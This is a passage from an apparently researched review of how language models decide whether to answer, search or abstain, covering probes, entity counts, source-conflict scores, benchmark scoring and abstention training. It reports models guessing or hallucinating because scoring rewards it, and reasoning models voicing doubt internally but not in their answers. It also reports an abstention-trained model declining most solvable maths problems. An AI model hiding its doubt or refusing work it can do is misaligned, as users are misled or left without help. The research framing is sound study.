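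Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the answering components a hundredfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining components by the same factor did not eliminate mistaken answers.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program that uses the activity of these components to decide whether to answer. The program decided correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preferences, and cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32% to 13%. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only about 0.53 on this task, probably because a model can give the same unfounded answer every time.

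The study covers only questions the model should not answer at all. The circuit may not work as well when a question has an answer that the model failed to learn, such as the year a museum was founded.

A model can also decline to answer for different reasons. Itai and colleagues compared ambiguous questions, questions that require information the model can't have, and harmful requests. For each reason, they wrote 64 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in a pair differing only in the relevant detail. One pair was the question of when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the version. They averaged the activations for each side of the pairs and took the difference, which gives a direction in activation space.

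Adding this direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Without the change, the model confidently answered 1940 to a question about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. After the researchers added the direction for ambiguity, it asked which bill the user meant.

The three directions overlapped slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 for missing knowledge and safety, and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. Changing one could affect another. When the researchers subtracted the safety direction, the model invented an actress for a film role that it had previously said it did not recall. Making a model less likely to refuse harmless requests might also make it more likely to invent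 facts. The evidence comes from only two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

### Detecting facts that have changed

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence scores and probes can detect facts that have changed since a model's training. Its 3,511 questions covered heads of government, sports coaches, the chairs of organisations and the owners of companies. Each question specified a year between 2010 and 2026, and the dates on which each person or owner took over came from Wikidata. The six models tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

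The researchers sorted the answers by comparing them with the full list of past and present holders. The examples in the table come from Llama 2, whose training data cutoff was September 2022.

| Kind of answer | Question | Llama 2's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Outdated, but the change came before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
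| Changed since the cutoff; names someone who had left before it | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Changed since the cutoff; names the holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Changed since the cutoff; names someone not on the list | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

For each model, Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the fact in a question had changed since the model's cutoff, then tested it on facts not used to train it. The first results were misleadingly good because the probe could use the year in the question. Only questions about a time after the cutoff can involve a changed fact. When the researchers kept only questions about years after the cutoff, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95.

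| Score | Average AUROC for detecting changed facts |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| Probe trained to recognise right answers | 0.53 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.57 |
| Probe trained on changed facts | 0.89 |

The successful probe used different information from the other probes. Its direction in activation space was almost perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. When the researchers removed those two directions from the activations and retrained the probe, its AUROC changed by no more than 0.001.

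The low figures for the other scores look worse than they are, because the task was to separate changed facts from unchanged ones and the models got most of both wrong. On unchanged facts across all years, Llama 2 gave 279 right answers and 1,741 wrong ones. With that mix, even a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have an AUROC of only about 0.57 for detecting change.

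Stale answers named an earlier holder of a post that had since changed hands. The models were less certain of these than of right answers, but more certain than when they invented a name. Average entropy was 1.12 for right answers, 1.99 for stale ones, and 2.93 for invented names. Flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale ones. The models were more confident in about 31% of stale answers than in the median right answer; the figure would have been 50% if the two kinds had been indistinguishable.

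These entropy figures cover answers like Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff, but not answers like Wolf, who was still in office then. In the invented club, they would apply to a model that named Moreau instead of Lindqvist. A model is probably even more confident about the person who held the post when its training text ended, but the study gives no separate figure. The samples are also small, with 18 to 190 such answers per model.

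To check that the probe measured something about the model and not just the question, Elbadry and colleagues gave identical questions to pairs of models with different training cutoffs. The questions covered facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, so only one model's training text could include the change. In twelve pairs, the probe gave the model with the earlier cutoff the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. The result held even for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1, whose cutoffs are three months apart.

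Because the questions were identical, the fame of the club or the type of post cannot explain the difference. However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the probes may have learned part of the difference from the labels. A model's training text cannot include changes that happened after it ended, so the probe must use indirect signs, such as how often clubs replace their coaches or how far the year in the question is past the cutoff. Keeping only later years makes the second sign weaker but does not remove it, since a post is more likely to have a new holder by 2026 than by 2023.

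The signal seems to have little effect on the models' answers. Removing a direction associated with stale answers changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10% of those from Mistral and Llama 3.1. All six models are small and old by current standards, and Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the largest models.

### Rare, changed and contested facts

Direct evidence shows that a model's uncertainty can reveal gaps in its knowledge of rare facts. On EntityQuestions, which includes many obscure subjects, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 and the probe reached 0.91. A model that has not learned when a museum opened will often give different years when asked repeatedly, and a developer can detect this without knowing the correct year.

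The signal can be much weaker on harder questions. The other model in Xi and colleagues' study answered only 6% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. On that benchmark, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 and the probe 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. One possible reason, based on Guo and Li's theory, is that a model with limited storage may rate some false claims as highly as true ones.

The direct evidence on changed facts comes from Elbadry and colleagues' small models. It supports the claim that many stale answers look confident, but not that all do. If a model consistently gives the same name for a team's coach, that suggests it learned the name well, but the coach may have left long ago. A probe trained on changed facts might help, but developers would have to train one for each model and first show that it works on a current chatbot.

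None of these studies tests confidence on contested questions. Yona and colleagues explicitly set such questions aside, and Elbadry and colleagues leave them for future work. We therefore have to infer what a score would show from how models produce answers. If training text were split 60 to 40 over whether moderate drinking is harmful, a model's ten answers might split six to four, giving a semantic entropy of 0.67. Ten answers to the museum question that split six to four between two years would get the same score, although no expert disputes the year.

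Later training could also teach the model to give one standard reply about alcohol. All ten answers would then agree and the entropy would be zero, whether the reply described the dispute or ignored it. The closest evidence is Jordanov and colleagues' comparison, in which five models were usually very confident though they often disagreed. A single model's confidence is therefore unlikely to show whether cardiologists agree.

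## Clues in the question and in the sources

A system can also judge a question using evidence from outside the model. It can count how often the subject appears in a large collection of text, estimate how soon the answer is likely to change, and check whether the pages it finds agree. Semantic entropy misses mistakes that a model repeats every time, but these clues can expose them.

### Popularity as a reason to search

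An early test of this idea used GPT-3, which is now obsolete. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA for *When Not to Trust Language Models*. It contains about 14,000 questions, generated from Wikidata, on 16 types of fact, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. The researchers measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

GPT-3 answered 34% of the questions correctly from memory and 41% when the prompt included a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia. Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong, usually because the paragraph did not contain the answer. A system that always made the better choice between memory and retrieval would have answered 51% correctly.

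Mallen and colleagues approximated that choice with a popularity threshold. The system searched if the subject had fewer page views than the threshold and otherwise relied on the model. Each type of fact had its own threshold, which the researchers chose to maximize accuracy on separate questions. In their best version, the model wrote itself a background passage when it did not search. This version got 46.5% right, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

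The right threshold depends on the model. Small models did best when they used search for almost every question, while GPT-3, with one search method, needed to search for only 40% of them. Today's models have memorized more facts and have better search tools, so the old thresholds are no longer useful. But the method needs only the question, so a system can apply it before the model starts answering.

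### Counting in the training text

Instead of using page views, a system can count mentions in the training text itself. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, describe a system that does this twice:

1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often each name in the question appears in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches.
2. After each sentence the model writes, a small program picks out pairs of names that the sentence connects. If a pair never appears within the same stretch of about 1,000 tokens, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence.

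To answer one question, the system had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's name was rare, so the system searched and found the director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then gave his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. Those two names never appeared together, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. It left Anna Żuławski's name out of the search because it could have led to irrelevant pages.

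The system ignores the words that connect two names, because the same relationship can be worded in many ways, such as "employed by" or "worked at". A count above zero therefore doesn't confirm a claim, since a director and an actress may appear together on hundreds of pages without being related.

Counting names in trillions of words would be far too slow if the program had to read the text each time. *Infini-gram* (2024) solves this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, then gets the count from the distance between them. With 1.4 trillion positions, it takes about 41 halvings to find each end. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

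The main drawback is that the index needs a lot of storage: seven bytes per token, or about 28 terabytes for the 4 trillion tokens that Min and colleagues used. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) needs much less space but is slower. Counting a phrase in a 2025 web crawl takes it from 0.03 to 8 seconds, depending on the phrase's length.

Min and colleagues tested their system on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training text. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several facts.

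| When the system searches | Searches per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 20.1% |
| Once for every question | 1.00 | 23.7% |
| When names in the question are rare | 0.76 | 27.6% |
| When names in a sentence never appear together | 1.82 | 30.2% |
| In both cases | 2.61 | 32.7% |

Searching only for rare names beat searching every time, with fewer searches. The best competing method, which relied on signals inside the model, got 25.3% right. The advantage was clearest for names that appeared no more than ten times. For these names, two methods that searched when the model seemed unsure did about as well as never searching, while counting how often names appeared added 10 to 17 points.

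### When the training text is secret

For models whose training text is secret, Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's training text as a stand-in. Compared with no search, accuracy on the same questions rose from 26.4% to 50.0% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 50.1% to 59.7% for GPT-5-chat. The stand-in probably works because developers draw on many of the same web pages, books and encyclopedias. Consistent with this, Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that are rare in one text collection tend to be rare in others. The method should work less well for subjects covered mainly in private or newer text.

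In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how well such counts predict whether a sentence is true. They took 700 sentences from a Llama model's answers, grouped them by how often the two names in each appeared together, and judged them by hand. When the names never appeared together, 24% of the sentences were correct, compared with 81% when they appeared together at least 20 times. A low count is therefore a useful warning, but a system that deleted every sentence with a count of zero would lose some true ones, and nearly one in five of the sentences with counts of at least 20 would still be wrong.

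The researchers also used counts from Wikipedia to train models. A sentence lost 0.2 points if its names never appeared together and gained 0.1 if they did so at least 20 times. A correct final answer gained 2 points and a wrong one lost 1, so the counts had only a small influence on the model. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 57.8% to 66.2% on trivia questions, compared with 59.6% after the same training without the counts. The trained model doesn't need an index to answer questions.

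Counting caught some errors that another AI model missed. GPT-4o-mini accepted a wrong postcode for the town of Ronkonkoma and a claim that Ella Fitzgerald's mother was called "Height Fitzgerald", though both had a count of zero. A model may lack the same rare facts as the model it checks, while a count doesn't depend on either model's memory.

### How soon the answer will change

Frequency gives no warning that a coach has left. For that, the system needs to know how long such answers usually last.

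In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) built RecencyQA to test whether models can estimate how often an answer changes. It has 4,031 questions in 12 classes, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that should never change. Llama 3.3 labelled each question 13 times, and the researchers kept the most common label. People also labelled 240 of the questions, and their majority choice matched the dataset's label 76% of the time and was at most one class away 81% of the time.

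The best of six open-weight models chose the exact class for 52% of questions. Another was within one class for 81%, about the same as the people, although only the people saw a short description of the circumstances. The models may also have had an advantage because another model wrote the labels. Still, the result suggests that the low exact score is partly due to vague boundaries between classes, such as the one between "a few months" and "a year".

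For 1,121 questions, how often the answer changes depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and not at all for years afterwards. Piryani and colleagues gave the model with the best exact score two descriptions of the circumstances for each of these questions, each with a different correct label. The model was right 47% of the time for one and 45% for the other, but right for both only 14.8% of the time. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 21%, so the model seems to stick to one label when it should switch.

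A system can compare a rough estimate of how often a fact changes with the age of the model's knowledge. Suppose a club changes its coach every two years on average, at random times, and the model's knowledge of the club ended six months ago. The chance that the coach has stayed is e^(−0.5/2), or 78%. That is below the 87.5% threshold for answering from memory in the earlier example with a search option, so the system should search, even if the model remembers the old coach perfectly.

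### Turning conflict into a score

Disagreement between sources is harder to predict from the question, but a system can measure it once it has searched. ConflictScore does this for a finished answer. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, July 2026) measures disagreement before answering and uses the result to decide what kind of answer to give.

The system retrieves five passages. A small model finds the answer each passage supports, merges different wordings of the same answer, and scores the strength of the evidence. If there are M possible answers, the system converts these scores as follows:

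support for an answer = its evidence / (total evidence in the passage + M)

ignorance = M / (total evidence in the passage + M)

An irrelevant passage has no evidence for any answer, so its ignorance is 1. To combine two passages, the system calculates the conflict K by multiplying one passage's support for each answer by the other's support for every different answer and adding up the results. Then:

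uncertainty = (ignorance of one × ignorance of the other) + 0.6 × K

The system answers directly if the uncertainty is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is above 0.65. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each relevant passage has evidence of 8 for one of them. Each passage's support for its answer is then 8/10, or 0.8, and its ignorance is 0.2.

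| Two passages (invented) | Conflict | Uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support the same answer | 0 | 0.04 | Answer |
| They support different answers | 0.64 | 0.42 | Describe the disagreement |
| Both are irrelevant | 0 | 1.00 | Abstain |

The remaining passages are added one at a time, and their order affects the result. With two such passages for one answer and one for the other, the formulas give an uncertainty of 0.22 if the single passage comes first or second, but 0.47 if it comes last. The system would therefore answer directly or describe a disagreement depending on how the search engine ranked the same three pages.

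Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions with unreliable or contradictory search results. It made unsupported claims in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks whether search results are relevant. Much of the difference came from declining to answer more often, 39.2% of the time compared with 25.1%. If all the unsupported claims were in the remaining responses, the rates among those were 57% and 60%, barely an improvement. But the evidence justified more of the system's refusals, 72.5% compared with 55.3% for Corrective RAG.

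The thresholds may not be the best ones either. Raising them to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced both unsupported claims and abstentions, but the system described conflicts slightly less often.

### Different conflicts need different responses

EvidentialRAG measures how much the passages conflict but doesn't identify why. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares passages in pairs and sorts each conflict into one of three types. When information has changed over time, it gives priority to the newest source and mentions the change. When opinions differ, it presents every view. When passages contradict each other on facts, it ranks the sources by criteria such as authority and recency and uses the highest-ranked one.

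The full system, which sorted conflicts by type, got 71.4% of the questions right, compared with 63.5% when it treated every conflict as factual. The researchers had planted most of the conflicts. The system did worst on differences of opinion, getting 60.4% right, partly because it often failed to recognise them.

ConflictRAG suits the coach question better because it takes the pages' dates into account. EvidentialRAG would be more likely to report a dispute that doesn't exist. But EvidentialRAG may do better on the drinking question. Whether moderate drinking harms the heart is a question of fact, so ConflictRAG could class the conflict as factual and follow a single source, hiding the disagreement among experts. ConflictRAG also has no rule for abstaining.

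Retrieved pages can also contradict the model's memory. ConflictRAG checks for this by having the model answer with and without the pages, and it follows the pages if the answers differ. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model separate scores for whether a text is on topic, whether its facts match, and whether the model could answer alone. Its detector reached an AUROC of 0.901 on statements based on Wikidata. Always following the pages is risky because Ahmed and colleagues found that one outdated document could overturn many correct answers.

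### A combined procedure

None of these studies tested all three clues together, but a system could combine them in this order:

1. Search unless the question asks for a specific name, place, date or number.
2. Search if the answer may well have changed since the model's knowledge ends.
3. Search if the subject is rare in the training text, or in a public stand-in for it.
4. If none of these applies, draft an answer from memory. Search if the subject and the answer never appear together.
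5. After a search, remove pages that no longer apply and count copies of the same text as one source.
6. Answer if the remaining pages agree, describe the disagreement if they conflict, and abstain if they contain no answer.

Step 1 is included because of the drinking question. Rarity and recency might not trigger a search for it, and without a search, the system would not detect that the sources conflict.

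| Question | What triggers a search | What the search finds (invented) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Nothing | No search | Answer from memory |
| Museum | The name appears in only 40 documents | The museum's website and a local history both give 1887 | Answer 1887 and cite them |
| Coach | Coaches often change within two years | An August page names Lindqvist and an October page names Okafor as his successor | Answer Okafor, with the date |
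| Drinking | It does not ask for a specific name, place, date or number | Reviews of the evidence reach different conclusions | Explain which way the evidence leans and why experts disagree |

### Where the procedure fails

A well-known bridge would pass the count in step 3 even if few texts give its opening year. Step 4 may not help, because long articles about the bridge mention dozens of years, and a wrong one can easily appear near its name. Setting separate thresholds for different types of fact, as Mallen and colleagues did, partly solves this. Averaging the counts, as QuCo-RAG does, can also hide a rare entity. If a question names both a museum with 40 mentions and France with millions, the average is far above 1,000. Using the lowest count would flag the museum but lead to more searches.

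Wording can also make the counts wrong. "NYC" doesn't count as a mention of "New York City", so a true claim may seem unsupported. Min and colleagues accept this because an unnecessary search does less harm than a missed error. Counting too many mentions is more serious. If someone asks about "the town museum", the phrase may appear in thousands of documents about other museums, and the system will treat an obscure subject as a common one. To avoid this, the system would have to work out which museum the user means before counting.

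Copied pages can make a disputed answer look settled. In the example above, one page on each side gives a calculated uncertainty of 0.42. If the system then receives three copies of one page, the uncertainty falls to 0.02 and the system answers directly, although it has no new evidence. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats all passages as equally reliable. ConflictRAG scores sources partly on whether they agree with the others, which Wang and colleagues warn may favour a wrong majority. Removing exact copies is easy, but a rewritten article that relies on the same source is much harder to recognise.

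An answer that is rare in the training text may still be easy to find elsewhere. The museum may give its founding year on its home page, where a search would find it immediately. When the count is low, the system should therefore search first and abstain only if the search fails.

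## Training and scoring models to say they do not know

Developers can judge a model's answers from outside, using probes and document counts, and can also train the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. How much they train for this depends partly on how tests score "I don't know", because they use test scores to choose between versions of a model.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

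When a test counts only right answers, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday may earn a point by guessing, but not by saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice on any question, however unsure the model is.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, an AI model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

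Deducting points for wrong answers removes this incentive to guess, because by Chow's rule guessing then raises the expected score only when the answer is likely enough to be right. Test designers have long used such penalties, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, as many human exams do. The instruction can also offer partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, deducting 3 points for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as giving 75% credit for "I don't know", since under either rule guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

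### Hidden and stated penalties

The researchers tested four leading models of early 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to see how the scoring rule affects which methods score well. They ran each model with and without a simple check against hallucination. With the check, the model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

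The table shows points per 100 questions without the check and then with it. In the "hidden" columns, the prompt did not mention scoring.

| Model | Hidden, no penalty | Hidden, penalty of 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
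| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The system threw away a right first answer whenever the second was different, and GPT-5 lost 7 right answers per 100 questions this way. The check also cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14%, as the difference between the first two columns shows. But accuracy counts only right answers, so a developer who looked at nothing else would reject the method.

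When the models were told the scoring, the check raised every score. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the gains in the "no penalty" column came from having the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The check also helped under a hidden penalty of 1, so penalising errors is enough to make it look worthwhile. Telling the models about the penalty helped separately, because they guessed less. Even without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 points to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

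The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they still overestimated their chances of being right and answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Those scores mean that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at 9.

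Stating the rule can also show whether a model gets fewer answers right because it declines more often or because it is less able to answer correctly. In the researchers' own run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini, which often declines, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini, which seldom declines, got 20.6% right. When the prompt told both to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, but GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's extra answers was right, so it was reasonable for the model to decline those questions.

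### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

*AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy and two other figures for each model:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. The table compares two invented models with similar knowledge on 1,000 questions.

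| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Partly right | Not attempted | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 500 | 100 | 20 | 380 | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| Always answers | 520 | 460 | 20 | 0 | 52% | 96% | 6 |

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when few of its answers are wrong. If a model gives 950 right answers and 40 wrong ones and abstains 10 times, only 4% of its answers are wrong. Its hallucination rate is still 80%, because the rate covers only the 50 questions it did not get right, and it answered 40 of those instead of abstaining.

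When *AA-Omniscience* appeared in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, only three models had a net score above zero. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the revised test, so a comparison of old and new scores understates their progress. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders at the start of November 2026:

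| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | roughly 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% | 4% | at most 46 |

The approximate figures follow from the published figures and the formulas. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, but it gave a wrong answer to about 22% of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate and gave a wrong answer to about 2% or 3% of all questions, but it gave at least 20 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.1.

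Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so it suits a user who would accept any answer more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 points and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, the developer finds out which training questions the model can't answer, then fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know" to those and to give the right answer to the rest. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a version of it for comparison. They had the model answer each question 256 times, and labelled the question as unknown if every answer was wrong.

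One weakness of such labels is that they describe what the model knew before training, and the training changes what it knows. Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could have answered. Before R-Tuning on factual questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 83.0% of a set of school maths problems right. Afterwards, it declined 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right.

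TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead, in which the model tries out answers and the developer's program rewards or penalises them. The usual reward has two values:

reward = +1 if the answer is right, −1 otherwise

TruthRL's reward has three:

reward = +1 if right, 0 if the model abstains, −1 if wrong

The training program compares several replies to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

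Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. With the two-valued reward, both get −1, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-valued reward, the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer gets −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

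The same reward discourages abstaining when the model usually knows the answer. If a group has two right answers and one abstention, the average reward is 0.67 and the abstention falls below it. Abstaining gets a positive advantage when the group has more wrong answers than right ones.

The table shows how the Llama model scored when it answered without retrieval on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The researchers trained the model on other questions from the same set.

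| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and by far the most wrong ones, because it eliminated abstention. TruthRL cut errors by almost two-thirds and lost only 1.4 points of accuracy. On the maths problems, TruthRL avoided R-Tuning's collapse, answering 84.6% correctly and declining to answer 2.7%.

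A third approach rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. In RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues describe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), the model gives a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

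Such a model still answers every question, so someone has to decide which confidence is too low.

### Does training beat a threshold?

A developer could instead use an external threshold to determine when a model abstains, as in selective prediction. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026. Because a system can reduce its error rate by answering fewer questions, they adjusted the threshold until both systems answered the same share.

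At equal coverage, training can reduce errors by improving the answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. The researchers separated these effects with an exact formula:

selective risk = r/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r is the original model's error rate on all questions, and c is the coverage. A is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

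Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 80 and declines 20. Among the 80, six wrong answers become right and two right answers become wrong, a net gain of four, so A is 4/80, or 5%. The original model gets 16 of the 20 declined questions wrong, so D is 80%. The formula gives 50% − 5% − 20% = 25%, which matches the 20 remaining errors among 80 answers.

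TruthRL's average D was 84.3%, far above the 59.5% for a threshold on token probabilities but no better than the 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. Its remaining advantage came from A, which averaged 5.1%. Training to abstain improved the model's answers, but a good confidence score was at least as good at deciding when to answer.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a method they call TAPS. They trained the model purely for accuracy, using the two-valued reward, then fitted a probe to its activations and set a threshold on the probe's score. The table shows average error rates for three models on three sets of questions. Within each row, all systems answered the same share of questions.

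| Abstention training | Error rate after that training | Original model with probe and threshold | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but its results were close to TruthRL's. TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL, which used different rewards for abstaining. Its average advantage was 1.5 points, which came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B. TAPS did slightly worse on the other two models.

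The stronger argument for TAPS is that a developer can change its threshold at any time. Changing TruthRL's behaviour requires retraining, which may not work. In theory, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining should make the model answer when it is at least 25%, 50% or 75% likely to be right. In eight of nine cases, coverage varied by less than five points across these rewards. Wei and colleagues had found a larger effect with retrieval, where the share of questions the model declined rose from 15% to 34%, so how well the reward controls abstention may depend on the training data and set-up.

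All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered from memory. TAPS also needs access to the activations and a set of graded answers. Accuracy training often damaged Llama's confidence signals, so the probe had to be refitted.

### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no answer that any model could know. "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" is unanswerable without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Besides missing details, the questions involved false assumptions, matters of opinion, unsolved problems and facts that had changed since training. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, gave a caveat or pointed out what was missing.

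Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made them worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths problems from which the researchers had removed essential information. These models often invented the missing details. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer.

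*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Wang and colleagues describe a program that stops a model's reasoning when expressions of doubt become too frequent. It looks for 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine". The system can then abstain or ask for more information. One version uses a conformal threshold to limit how often the program interrupts work on answerable questions.

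The 24% figure rests on only two pairs of models, and later results suggest that longer reasoning is not the main cause. When o4-mini reasoned more, its rate of correct abstention fell only from 46.6% to 45.4%. In a 2026 test of invented terms, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made up fewer answers with medium reasoning than with low. The reward used in training is a more likely cause. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention declined in one family of models after the training stage that rewarded correct answers to maths problems and other checkable tasks, as we would expect from the two-valued reward.

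### When search makes abstaining harder

Search helps a model answer questions, but it can also return material that makes an unanswerable question look answerable. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones included who won the 2030 football World Cup and what the capital of Georgia is, which needs clarification because Georgia could mean the country or the US state.

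With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the paper reports that correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, so for most models searching helped much more than it hurt.

The retrieved documents made a much bigger difference. Models correctly abstained from answering unanswerable questions 89–99% of the time when a search returned only documents indicating that the question had no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when it returned only documents suggesting an answer. People seldom write pages about what nobody knows, so only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that a question had no answer.

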